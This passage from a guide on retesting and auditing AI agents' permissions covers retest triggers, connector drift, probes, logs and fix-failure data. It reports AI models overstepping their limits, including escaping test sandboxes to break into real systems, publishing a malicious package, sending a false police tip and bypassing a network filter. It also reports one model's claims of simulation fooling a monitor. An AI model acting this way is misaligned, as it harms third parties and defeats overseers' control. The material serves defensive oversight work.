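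The estimate counts only one request per ticket, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another way after a refusal. Suppose the agent rewords a refused email and asks again, up to three requests in all, and reviewers judge each version independently. The chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, which raises the leak rate to about 11.6%. The operator can avoid this by ending the task after the first refusal.

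### What approval can stop

Reviewers can catch harm that nobody wrote a rule against. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In an example adapted from the log, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Deleting a branch or a job is often legitimate, so a fixed rule against it would block normal work. The person who gave the instruction is usually the best judge of what it meant.

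People do sometimes refuse actions that an agent should not take. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, some of them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent. The user would be less likely to make that mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

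Approval is most valuable when the action is irreversible, since an operator reading a log learns about an email only after it was sent. NVIDIA reserves approval for cases that nobody anticipated. Fixed rules block access to the most sensitive files even if a user would approve it, other rules allow routine work without approval, and a person decides only the remaining cases. This keeps requests few enough for people to read.

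The support agent could follow the same plan. The mail service could send standard acknowledgements without review and refuse any reply addressed to someone other than the person who filed the ticket. That person may still be the attacker, so the service would hold all remaining replies for a reviewer, who could notice if one describes another customer's account.

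## Logs and permission audits after the retest

If someone gives the support agent a new role the day after its retest, the chat service's earlier refusal is no longer evidence that the path is closed. The new role is a retest trigger, which is a change or event that invalidates earlier evidence about a path and returns the path to "pending retest" status. The operator has to notice these triggers and decide how much to retest.

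### How a closed path reopens

Sometimes a supplier reopens the path by updating its tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface in which each outside service runs a server that lists its tools. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads data today may expose a write action or a new destination after an update. If the support agent's ticketing connector gained an action that emails any address, the agent would have another way to send data out and four more disclosure paths, even though nobody at the company had changed a permission.

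Such updates are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. Of the 8,900, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name, a change the protocol never reveals to clients that have already installed the server. The registry keeps no record of servers' tools, so a server could add a write action without leaving any trace there, though many of the recorded changes may be harmless, such as a reworded description. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tools and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to research by Stein cited in *An Empirical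 Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

The operator's own staff can also reopen a path through permission drift, the slow build-up of access as a team adds roles and never removes them. Staff can also make an exception permanent by accident when approving an action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that can offer "Allow once" next to an option that also allows future low-risk actions.

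A new tool can reopen a closed path when the agent combines it with an old one. Suppose the company gives the support agent a tool that copies a folder to a partner's website. The agent's shell can no longer reach the internet, but it can write a customer record into that folder. Testing each tool separately would miss this.

Replacing the model can change what an agent attempts even when its permissions stay the same, as AISI's comparison of OpenAI's models showed. The agent's memory can also change what it attempts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could come to treat a stored preference for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, as approval to skip confirmation on a purchase.

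A platform fault can make a path look closed when it isn't. OpenAI once reported on its status page that write actions for some ChatGPT workspace connectors had been switched off automatically. A tester retesting during that fault would have seen writes fail for a reason unrelated to the narrowed permissions, and the path would have reopened when OpenAI fixed the fault.

### The smallest retest for each trigger

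OpenAI advises operators to review an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and operators would probably start skipping some. A smaller retest is enough when the change affects one part of the path and the evidence about the other parts still holds.

| Trigger | Part of the path it affects | Smallest retest |
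|---|---|---|
| A connector gains an action or destination | The step that uses the connector, and possibly a new way out | Keep the new action off, add it to the permission map, and test the new paths before enabling it |
| A role or group gains a grant | What the agent can read or do | Repeat the denial check on the policy, then resend the request that the service should refuse |
| A one-time exception becomes permanent | The approval gate | Remove the stored approval, then submit a similar action and confirm that it waits for a person |
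| The company adds a tool or data source | Combinations with existing tools | Search the map again and attack the new paths |
| Outsiders gain a new way to send the agent text | The start of the path | Repeat the attack through the new input |
| The model changes | What the agent attempts | Repeat the attack runs and some ordinary tasks |
| The harness changes | The tool list and the handling of tool calls | Check the tool list, resend the direct requests and repeat the attack runs |
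| The reviewers, their screen or their workload change | The decision at the approval gate | Repeat the seeded requests |
| A service recovers from an outage | Any refusal that the service enforces | Send one request it should refuse and one it should allow |
| A closed step works again, or someone reports a leak | Possibly the whole path | Replay the original attack, run variants and search for other routes |

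The table is useful only if the operator knows what changed. If a supplier announces "improvements" to a connector without giving details, the operator should assume that every step using it needs a retest.

OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them, which leaves time for testing. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new plugins and apps are generally off by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Administrators should still check what happens when an app that is already enabled gains a new action.

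### Alerts, scans and reviews

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* combines automated checks with human review. Software watches for changes to agents' policies and roles and alerts the security team in near real time. A second tool continually analyses the agents' permissions and lists overly broad or unused access. The team works through this list each week, starting with the most severe findings. People also hold formal reviews, more often for agents that have broad permissions or can change production data.

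AWS argues that permission audits need both software and people. Software can report that an agent has stopped using a permission, but it can't determine whether the agent will need it next month or whether somebody expected yesterday's policy change. Without people to act on them, the findings accumulate. Reviews that rely only on people happen too rarely to catch drift in time.

The list of unused permissions helps find forgotten access. If the support agent had not started the reporting workflow for six months, its permission to do so could appear there. But the list is a poor guide to which permissions are dangerous. Shell access, for example, would never appear because the agent uses it every day.

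The alerts cover policies in AWS, so they miss cases where a ticketing connector run by another company gains a write action without any AWS policy changing. The operator can catch some of these changes by storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a text) of each connector's tool list and comparing it with a new one every day. If the hashes differ, the list has changed and somebody should read it. This check can still miss a change in what a tool does, because the supplier can rewrite the code behind the tool without touching its description.

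### Access left on idle agents

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks in 2026. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180 days. The dormant agents still held their credentials and connections, and outsiders could start about a quarter of them by sending a request to a web address that didn't verify the sender.

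Some of these agents may still be in use. An agent that runs once a quarter goes about 91 days between runs, so a 60-day cutoff would count it as idle roughly a third of the time. The 180-day figure is stronger evidence of neglect because even a quarterly agent would have run by then. The sample comes from one vendor's customers, so it can't establish how common idle agents are elsewhere, but it does show that agents often keep their access when nobody is using them.

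A retest can miss an older copy of an agent that still has permissions the current one has lost. If the invented company had built a pilot version of its support agent in the spring and never switched it off, the pilot might still have the chat tool. Its log would be empty, and no change would prompt anyone to check the pilot. An inventory of every enabled agent, listing its owner and the date of its last run, would reveal it.

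Researchers have paid little attention to taking access away from agents. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works about agents that keep memory, permissions or other state between tasks. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. They found methods for granting and checking permission but "almost none to revoke it dynamically", though they gave no exact count for revocation.

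The figure of 72 is approximate because two coders don't always agree on what a paper covers, and Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates. But they deliberately searched for work on governance, so their survey probably overstates the share of the field devoted to it. The survey covers research papers, but commercial directories do have ways to revoke access.

One of the few exceptions in the survey is a design that would help with idle agents. An agent that received its authority from a parent loses it within a fixed time after the parent stops sending a regular signal, so access ends by default when the parent shuts down. Ding and colleagues say that research has largely left open how to revoke authority that an agent has already passed on to others. The support agent's operator would face this problem if the reporting workflow had started further jobs.

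### What refusals and silence can mean

A logged refusal of the agent's post to the chat service proves that the control worked for that request and that configuration. Suppose the service logs five refusals in the week after the operator removes the chat tool and none in the following month. The agent may have stopped trying, perhaps because no malicious tickets arrived. The service may have stopped recording refusals. Or the agent may have started posting through the reporting workflow, whose posts appear in the log as permitted actions by a different account.

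Comparing several logs helps tell these apart. OpenAI describes three sources: a gateway that records which actions the agent attempted, the machine the agent runs on, and the harness, whose records can help explain why the agent acted. If the harness recorded a tool call and the gateway has no matching entry, either the call bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to log it. If neither recorded a call while the agent was reading tickets as usual, the agent probably didn't attempt one.

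The operator can look for another route by again working backwards from the external chat, this time through the log of everything that reached it. This works only if the logs are detailed enough. OpenAI's minimum for a log entry includes who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, any approval or policy decision, and what actually changed. An entry that records only "call allowed" would not show whether a customer record had left the company.

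Refusals can be misleading when the agent can get the same data elsewhere. OpenAI notes that controls on an app's direct actions don't necessarily restrict information that ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. A log could therefore show many refused requests for a document while the agent reads a synced copy.

Agents also exceed their tasks through requests that no service refuses. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models, without an attacker, on tasks that each had a permitted method and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searched private customer history and a manager's mailbox. The most common problem was collecting too much data early in the task. If the agent's credentials allow such reads, the log will record them as ordinary successes, and a reviewer has to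 compare them with the task to spot the problem.

The same experiment shows why a log with few violations is weak evidence of restraint. Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its authority in only 2.9% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it completed only 26.9% of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% and exceeded its authority in 57.1% of runs. Every task was designed to tempt the model to exceed its authority, so these rates are much more useful for comparing models than for predicting behaviour in ordinary work. An operator who replaces a weak model with a capable one should expect more activity in the log, some of which may be unauthorised.

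### A request that should always fail

The operator can remove some of this uncertainty by creating the attempts. A scheduled probe is a harmless request that a control should always refuse, sent automatically at regular intervals. For the support agent, a small program could use the agent's own credential to post the words "scheduled test" to the external chat. It would work as follows:

1. Send the request from the same machine and network as the agent, because a rule may treat other locations differently.
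2. Check that the service refuses it for the expected reason. An expired password also produces a failure, but it proves nothing about the agent's permissions.
3. Send a second request that the service should allow, such as reading a test record with the same credential. If both fail, the service or the credential may simply be out of order.
4. Check that the refusal appears in the log, which also tests the logging.
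5. Raise an alarm if the post succeeds. If any other check fails, report the result as inconclusive and investigate.

The message must be harmless even if it gets through, so it should contain no customer data and go to a channel the company controls. The chat service must apply the same rule to that channel as to the others, or the probe won't show how the service handles them.

Government standards already require something similar for security functions in general. Control SI-6 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards body NIST, requires organisations to verify that chosen security functions work and to alert staff when a test fails. According to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*, FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires these tests when a system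 starts or restarts, when an authorised user asks for them, and at least monthly.

A monthly probe could leave a reopened path undetected for up to a month, and for about 15 days on average. An hourly probe would cut the average to 30 minutes and use few resources. Infrequent probes can also miss short openings entirely. If an administrator restores the chat permission for two hours during maintenance, an hourly probe would detect it, but a probe that runs once a day at a fixed time would have only a 2/24, or about 8%, chance of doing so.

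Each probe tests only the request it sends, so the chat probe would not detect posts from the reporting workflow. The operator needs one probe for each step that a control is supposed to stop, including one that tries to reach an outside address from the shell and one that submits an email without approval. A new connector action has no probe until someone writes one.

### Retesting by date or by event

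Calendar-based retesting repeats the checks at fixed intervals, while event-based retesting repeats them when something changes. They miss different things.

| What happens | Event-based retesting | Monthly retesting |
|---|---|---|
| A role gains a grant | Catches it within minutes if an alert covers that system | May take a month |
| Someone adds a grant and removes it two days later | Catches it if the alert works | Probably misses it |
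| A supplier changes a tool's code but not its description | Misses it | Catches it only if the test runs the tool |
| An agent sits idle for six months | Misses it, because nothing happens | Catches it if the inventory is complete |
| The reviewers' workload grows a little each week | Misses it unless someone has set a limit | Catches it if the test includes seeded requests |
| A stronger attacking model comes out | Misses it unless the operator lists this as a trigger | Catches it if the test uses the new model |

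A third option is to check most often whatever has changed most in the past. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this with 89 days of data from the MCP registry. Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would find about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, even though the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. It would find only about 10% of all the servers whose descriptions changed, because roughly half of those were new and had no history.

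Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole registry periodically. The workload would be manageable, since the registry had about two description changes a day for every 1,000 servers, or about three a month for a company that used 50 typical servers. However, these descriptions are public summaries of at most 100 characters, and Bharti did not observe the live tools, which may change more often. Combining both methods probably makes sense for agents' permissions too, since a new agent or connector has no history either.

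There is little evidence about how often the periodic checks should run. AWS says the schedule should match the agent's risk, but it gives no figures for how many problems different schedules catch. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, proposes continuous independent testing of security products, including tests of whether fixes work. Liles says researchers still need to establish which methods work and what they cost.

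For the support agent, the operator could run the probes every hour, compare the connectors' tool lists every day, and repeat the relevant tests after any trigger in the earlier table. A full retest every three months would cover changes that these checks miss. It should begin with a new list of every account that can post to the external chat and use the strongest attacking model available at the time.

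## Incident reports and studies of fixes that failed

How useful a retest is depends partly on how often fixes fail. If nearly every fix worked, an operator could reasonably check only a few. Two large 2026 datasets suggest that security fixes often fail, though both cover program code, not agents' permissions.

### Failed fixes in training and in AI-written patches

SecureFlag, a company that trains software developers in security, analysed 805,663 attempts to fix flaws on its training platform over two years. About a quarter failed, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. For broken access control, where a program lets people do things they aren't authorised to do, about three in ten failed. Some developers switched off the control they were supposed to apply, and others rewrote the code in a way that kept the flaw. Many of them probably thought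 their fix had worked, since developers asked for hints less often here than on most other kinds of flaw.

The data don't fully support the article's headline. SecureFlag counted attempts in training exercises, and nobody knows whether developers fail as often at work, where colleagues may review their changes.

1Password, which makes a password manager, tested patches written by AI models. It gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and each model wrote 540 patches for each one. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company updated in October, leaves out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official fix. The other 6,080 came out as follows:

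| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a success rate of 47%, close to the sum of the first two rows. That sum is the better figure for someone who only wants to know whether an attack still works, but the first row matters more to people who use the software. Giving the models only correct guidance helped less than one might expect, raising the share of clean fixes to 31%. Wrong guidance lowered it to 15%.

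More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. They blocked one path to a dangerous component but left the component in place, where a different input might still reach it. Such a patch would pass a replay of the original attack but could fail against a variant. Removing the support agent's chat tool is the same kind of mistake when the reporting workflow can still post to the chat.

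Neither failure rate applies directly to narrowing permissions. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet write in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that they chose vulnerabilities whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths, so these were harder than most. The same two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. CyberScoop notes that the test did not include newer models with stronger security skills. Removing a permission is also simpler than rewriting code, because it often takes only one setting to make a service refuse the request every time. When the removal fails, the cause is more likely to be a second account, a group or an old token than a badly written edit, and neither study measures how often that happens.

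A rough failure rate still helps in interpreting a retest that passes. Suppose that replaying the original attack catches 60% of failed fixes. If 25 of every 100 fixes fail, the replay catches 15 and misses 10, so 10 of the 85 fixes that pass (about 12%) have failed. At 1Password's rate of 53.9%, about 32% of the fixes that pass would have failed. If testing variants of the attack and searching for other routes raised the catch rate to 90%, those figures would fall to about 3% and 10%. The 60% and 90% are invented, but a pass is weaker evidence that a fix works when fixes fail often or the test is narrow.

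### Test environments that were not offline

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

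Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this until the review. In four runs Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

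Both companies had assumed the environment was offline, when someone had only intended to make it so. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem. The support agent's scheduled probes are the same kind of check.

The July review also missed some of the evidence. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts (records of what a model did in each run), and the agent overlooked a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating the incidents. It included records of a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model gained administrator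 access to a third party's system and read one person's private information.

In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A further report followed in October.

| Published | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
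|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three incidents |
| September 9 | The batch missed in July | A fourth incident |
| September 9 | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and no others "of similar or worse severity" |
| October 9 | Tests on real websites, internal use and training with internet access | Four kinds of less severe unintended action |

### How much a clean search proves

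Infosecurity Magazine reported the September result as no cases beyond the four. Anthropic's claim was narrower and covered only cases at least as severe as those it already knew about. The October cases contradict the magazine's version but not Anthropic's, because Anthropic considers them less severe. An operator who writes "no other incidents found" should say what would have counted as an incident.

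The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning as for the 60 clean runs, this check alone can't rule out that the search misses about half of all incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the search and may have designed it with them in mind, which would make the check weaker.

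Each stage of the search could have missed something. The first stage filtered out about 98% of the transcripts, so Claude would never have read one that showed no recognisable sign of internet access. The second stage relied on a model's judgement of what other models had done. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the malicious package, because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the repetition led the monitor to accept the claim. The second-stage review could have made the same mistake, though nothing suggests that it did.

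AI searches can also give different answers from one run to the next. Help Net Security's *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (2026) reports that Contrast Security, which sells application security software, ran one AI scanner three times on identical code, and only 17% of the findings came up again. Three different scanners agreed on 5%. Contrast has a commercial reason to criticise such scanners, and looking for flaws in code is a different task from reading transcripts. Still, it would be unwise to rely on one tool finding nothing in a single run.

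Suppose the invented company searches six months of the support agent's logs for leaked customer records and finds none. If the reporting workflow writes to a separate log, the company has repeated Anthropic's July mistake of not searching the place where the leak would appear. Working backwards from the external chat would avoid this. The company can also estimate how many leaks the search catches by planting 20 fake ones in a copy of the logs. If the search finds 18, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%.

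### What Anthropic paused and restarted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began the review. It later paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the state of this work on August 31.

| Work on unreleased models | Position on August 31 |
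|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests by outside partners | Resumed, with new practices for the partners |
| Internal cybersecurity tests | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Most reinforcement learning | Resumed |
| Some high-risk training environments | Paused until a person has reviewed them |
| Other high-risk training environments | Waiting for an updated monitor |

Before restarting the internal tests, Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Partners must now follow a set of practices, including checking the isolation before every evaluation. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution.

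Only part of Anthropic's follow-up was a retest. Anthropic ran monitors over the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's isolated environments to reach something forbidden. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to external harm. Anthropic was still working on these misconfigurations on August 31, after its internal tests had resumed.

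On September 9 it published results from a test closer to a replay of the incidents. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in them. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three July cases, and the automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two. This is good evidence that the same actions would now be harder to carry out, but weaker evidence about actions that don't look like an attack.

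The October report described several such incidents. Some came from tests in which Claude was supposed to use real websites, so sealing off the offline tests would not have prevented them. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese account of the report, describes a case in which the test copy of a government form would not open and an unreleased model submitted the form on the real agency's site. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder. The site classed the statement as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

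The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says that when Haiku sent the statement, its written instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The case is evidence of a type of path that the August changes weren't mainly designed for. It doesn't show that those changes failed, because Haiku sent the statement on July 18, before they were made.

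Anthropic says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It still decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work, according to ITmedia. Confirming this before restoring access is safer than the approach in August, when the tests restarted before Anthropic had fixed every known misconfiguration.

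Anthropic had already tried a stricter process in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In a separate effort that spring, Anthropic tried to tighten security across the company but overlooked evaluations, especially those built by third parties, where the July incidents happened.

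### OpenAI's restart and the September incident

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions that the Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to pause work too. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September.

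On September 20, 23 days after that restart, an agent in a training run got past a filter on outgoing connections and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the new pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

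It is tempting to conclude that the August fixes failed, but the dates can't show that. There are at least three explanations, and each would call for a different repair:

- OpenAI had meant to close this route and its retest missed the gap. It would then need a better test.
- Nobody had listed the route, so no fix or test covered it. It would then need a better path analysis.
- The route was closed in August and a later change reopened it. It would then need a trigger that catches such changes.

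The July agents exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment's software, while the September agent got around a network filter, so repairing the July flaw would not have stopped it. But in both cases an agent contacted an outside system from a place that was supposed to prevent this. OpenAI's aim in August covered the September route if it was to stop any unapproved outside contact, but not if it was to repair one flaw.

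An outsider can't tell from the restart date which aim applied, or whether the September run used the same environment as the run OpenAI had restarted. A useful restart notice would list the routes each change was meant to close, the tests repeated on the new configuration, and anything still untested. Without that information, outsiders can tell that OpenAI restarted a run and that another agent later got out, but not which part of the process was at fault.

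### What a case can establish

A single intrusion disproves the claim that an environment is sealed, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30% of runs.

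These figures are compatible because most of the 141,006 runs probably gave Claude no reason to look outside the exercise, while the simulation was designed to give it one. The first figure is also a minimum, since it counts only the incidents the search found.

One run is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its most recent model had stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real. Researchers later restarted that model from various points in the same transcript, and it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

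Early explanations are also provisional. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. The difference matters for the repair because a sealed connection would have prevented all four incidents, but a model that explains away warning signs can cause harm through any other access it has.

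Counting public incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches harder will find more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that companies have no legal duty to report an incident until they know about it. The January intrusion went unnoticed until August. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false statement on October 8, 82 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, but this requirement won't reveal undetected incidents.

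Operators can still base their own tests on other companies' incidents. The false police report, for instance, suggests a route that may be missing from the support agent's map. If yesterday's network restriction lets the shell reach a few approved websites, and one has a public contact form, the agent could submit a customer record through that form. The tester can try this with an invented record on a copy of the form that the company controls.

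## Assigning a status and stating the residual risk

By mid-October the invented company has several kinds of evidence about its support agent. The chat service has refused the agent's request, 60 attack runs have leaked nothing through the chat tool, and reviewers have worked through 40 seeded emails. The shell has a new network rule that nobody has tried to get past. The company now needs to assign each path a status and state the residual risk so that a manager can act on it without reading the logs.

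### Four questions in order

Whoever assigns a path's status should ask these four questions in order and stop as soon as an answer settles it.

1. Does valid evidence exist for the configuration now in force? If not, the path is pending retest, whatever its status was last month.
2. Does a control outside the model prevent a necessary step? If not, someone can still complete the path. It is reduced if the evidence shows that this now happens less often, does less harm or requires approval. Otherwise it is open.
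3. Did a tester see the control refuse that step? If not, the path is pending retest.
4. Do other routes to the same effect remain? The answer doesn't change this path's status, but it limits what the company can say about the effect.

Evidence can pass the first question and fail the third, as with attack runs in which the agent never tried to post to the chat, or a solver's proof about a policy file. OpenAI says that validation should show the control working at the boundary, with a record of what the agent attempted and what happened. IMDA, Singapore's authority for media and digital technology, gives similar advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Before deployment, the operator should attempt disallowed actions to check that the restrictions work.

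An AI model that reviews the agent's actions is separate from the agent, but a persuasive message may still get past it. OpenAI classes review models as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A path that depends on one can therefore be rated "reduced" at best.

For the support agent, the questions give these results:

| Question | Chat tool | Email | Shell | Reporting workflow |
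|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid evidence for the present configuration? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Necessary step prevented outside the model? | Yes | No, a reviewer can allow it | – | No |
| Refusal observed? | Yes | – | – | – |
| Status | Blocked | Reduced | Pending retest | Open |

The last column covers a case in which a tester has used the forgotten reporting workflow to post a planted record to the external chat. Nobody has changed that route, so there is no change to retest.

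In a company with hundreds of agents, this rule could leave so many paths pending that people learn to ignore the label. But the missing evidence is often one refused request, which takes minutes to collect. Wrongly calling a path blocked is also a worse mistake than leaving it pending unnecessarily, as with out-of-date permission maps.

### Blocks that expire, suppliers' controls and failed tests

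The chat service rejects the agent's own credential, so the four paths through the chat tool are blocked. They should keep that status because the repair worked and doesn't need to be redone. But a customer record can still reach the same chat through the reporting workflow, so the report should not claim that this is no longer possible. The register should list the workflow's paths separately and link them to the blocked ones, so that anyone who looks up the effect finds both.

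Some blocks have an end date. Suppose the network team cuts off all outside traffic from the shell for 14 days during an investigation, and a tester confirms that the block works. The status is then "blocked until 27 October". On that date it should change to pending retest automatically, because the person who set the block may have forgotten it. Until a tester has checked what replaced the block, the company should plan as though the path were open.

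If the agent holds a credential only during a recurring window, such as two hours a day, the path is closed for the other 22 hours, but a malicious ticket can stay in the queue until the agent reads it during the window. The path is reduced if the window makes attacks rarer, for example because the agent reads only some tickets during those hours. If it reads every ticket during the window, the path is open.

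OpenAI says that when a supplier runs the agent's platform, the customer is still responsible for configuring and validating the access it grants. It also warns that the customer may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure, and should find out what evidence the supplier can provide. A written assurance from the supplier is useful, but it doesn't replace observing that the system refuses a forbidden request. The customer can often test this without seeing inside the service, by sending the request from its own account. If the contract prohibits such tests, the path stays pending retest, and the register can add that the supplier says the path is closed.

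IMDA suggests asking suppliers for narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier lacks them, IMDA advises the company to consider another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent. In one of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents built into suppliers' software to each supplier's own systems. A company that enforces such a limit itself can test it without the supplier's help.

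A retest can also fail to run. If the dashboard keeps showing the last result, it can display "blocked" for a path that nobody has rechecked. The status should return to "pending retest" if the missed test was needed because something had changed or the old evidence had expired.

Partial results are usable if the tester labels them as partial in the register. Suppose a tester plans 60 runs against the shell, and the test server crashes after 22 clean ones. By the formula used for the chat runs, 22 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 13% per attempt, compared with 4.9% if all 60 had been clean. The 13% bound also assumes that the crash was unrelated to the attack. If the agent crashed the server while trying to get out, the missing runs may be the ones most relevant to the risk.

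### Labels from software security

Operators may want to reuse labels that their security teams already know. VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format for reporting whether a known flaw affects a piece of software. As CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, defines it, a VEX document gives the status of a product or component with respect to a vulnerability. An earlier explanation of the format, CISA (2022), requires one of four statuses. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gives each a short definition:

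| VEX status | Meaning | Nearest status for an agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The vulnerability needs no remediation | None, because the path would not be on the register |
| Affected | The supplier recommends action | Open or reduced |
| Fixed | These product versions contain a fix | Blocked, but without a required retest |
| Under investigation | The supplier does not yet know | Pending retest |

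VEX works because everyone who runs the same version of a program has the same code. An agent's paths depend on the permissions, accounts and connections each company gives it, so two companies can run identical software and have different paths. A path may also contain no vulnerability, only permitted actions that cause harm when combined.

The four statuses also don't cover partial improvements. *Vulnerability Annotations and VEX*, documentation from the software-security company Anchore, lists reasons a supplier can give for "not affected". One is that the product has built-in protections that completely prevent exploitation by known methods and that users cannot configure or disable. An approval gate meets neither condition. Even the chat service's refusal might not qualify, because an administrator could restore the permission.

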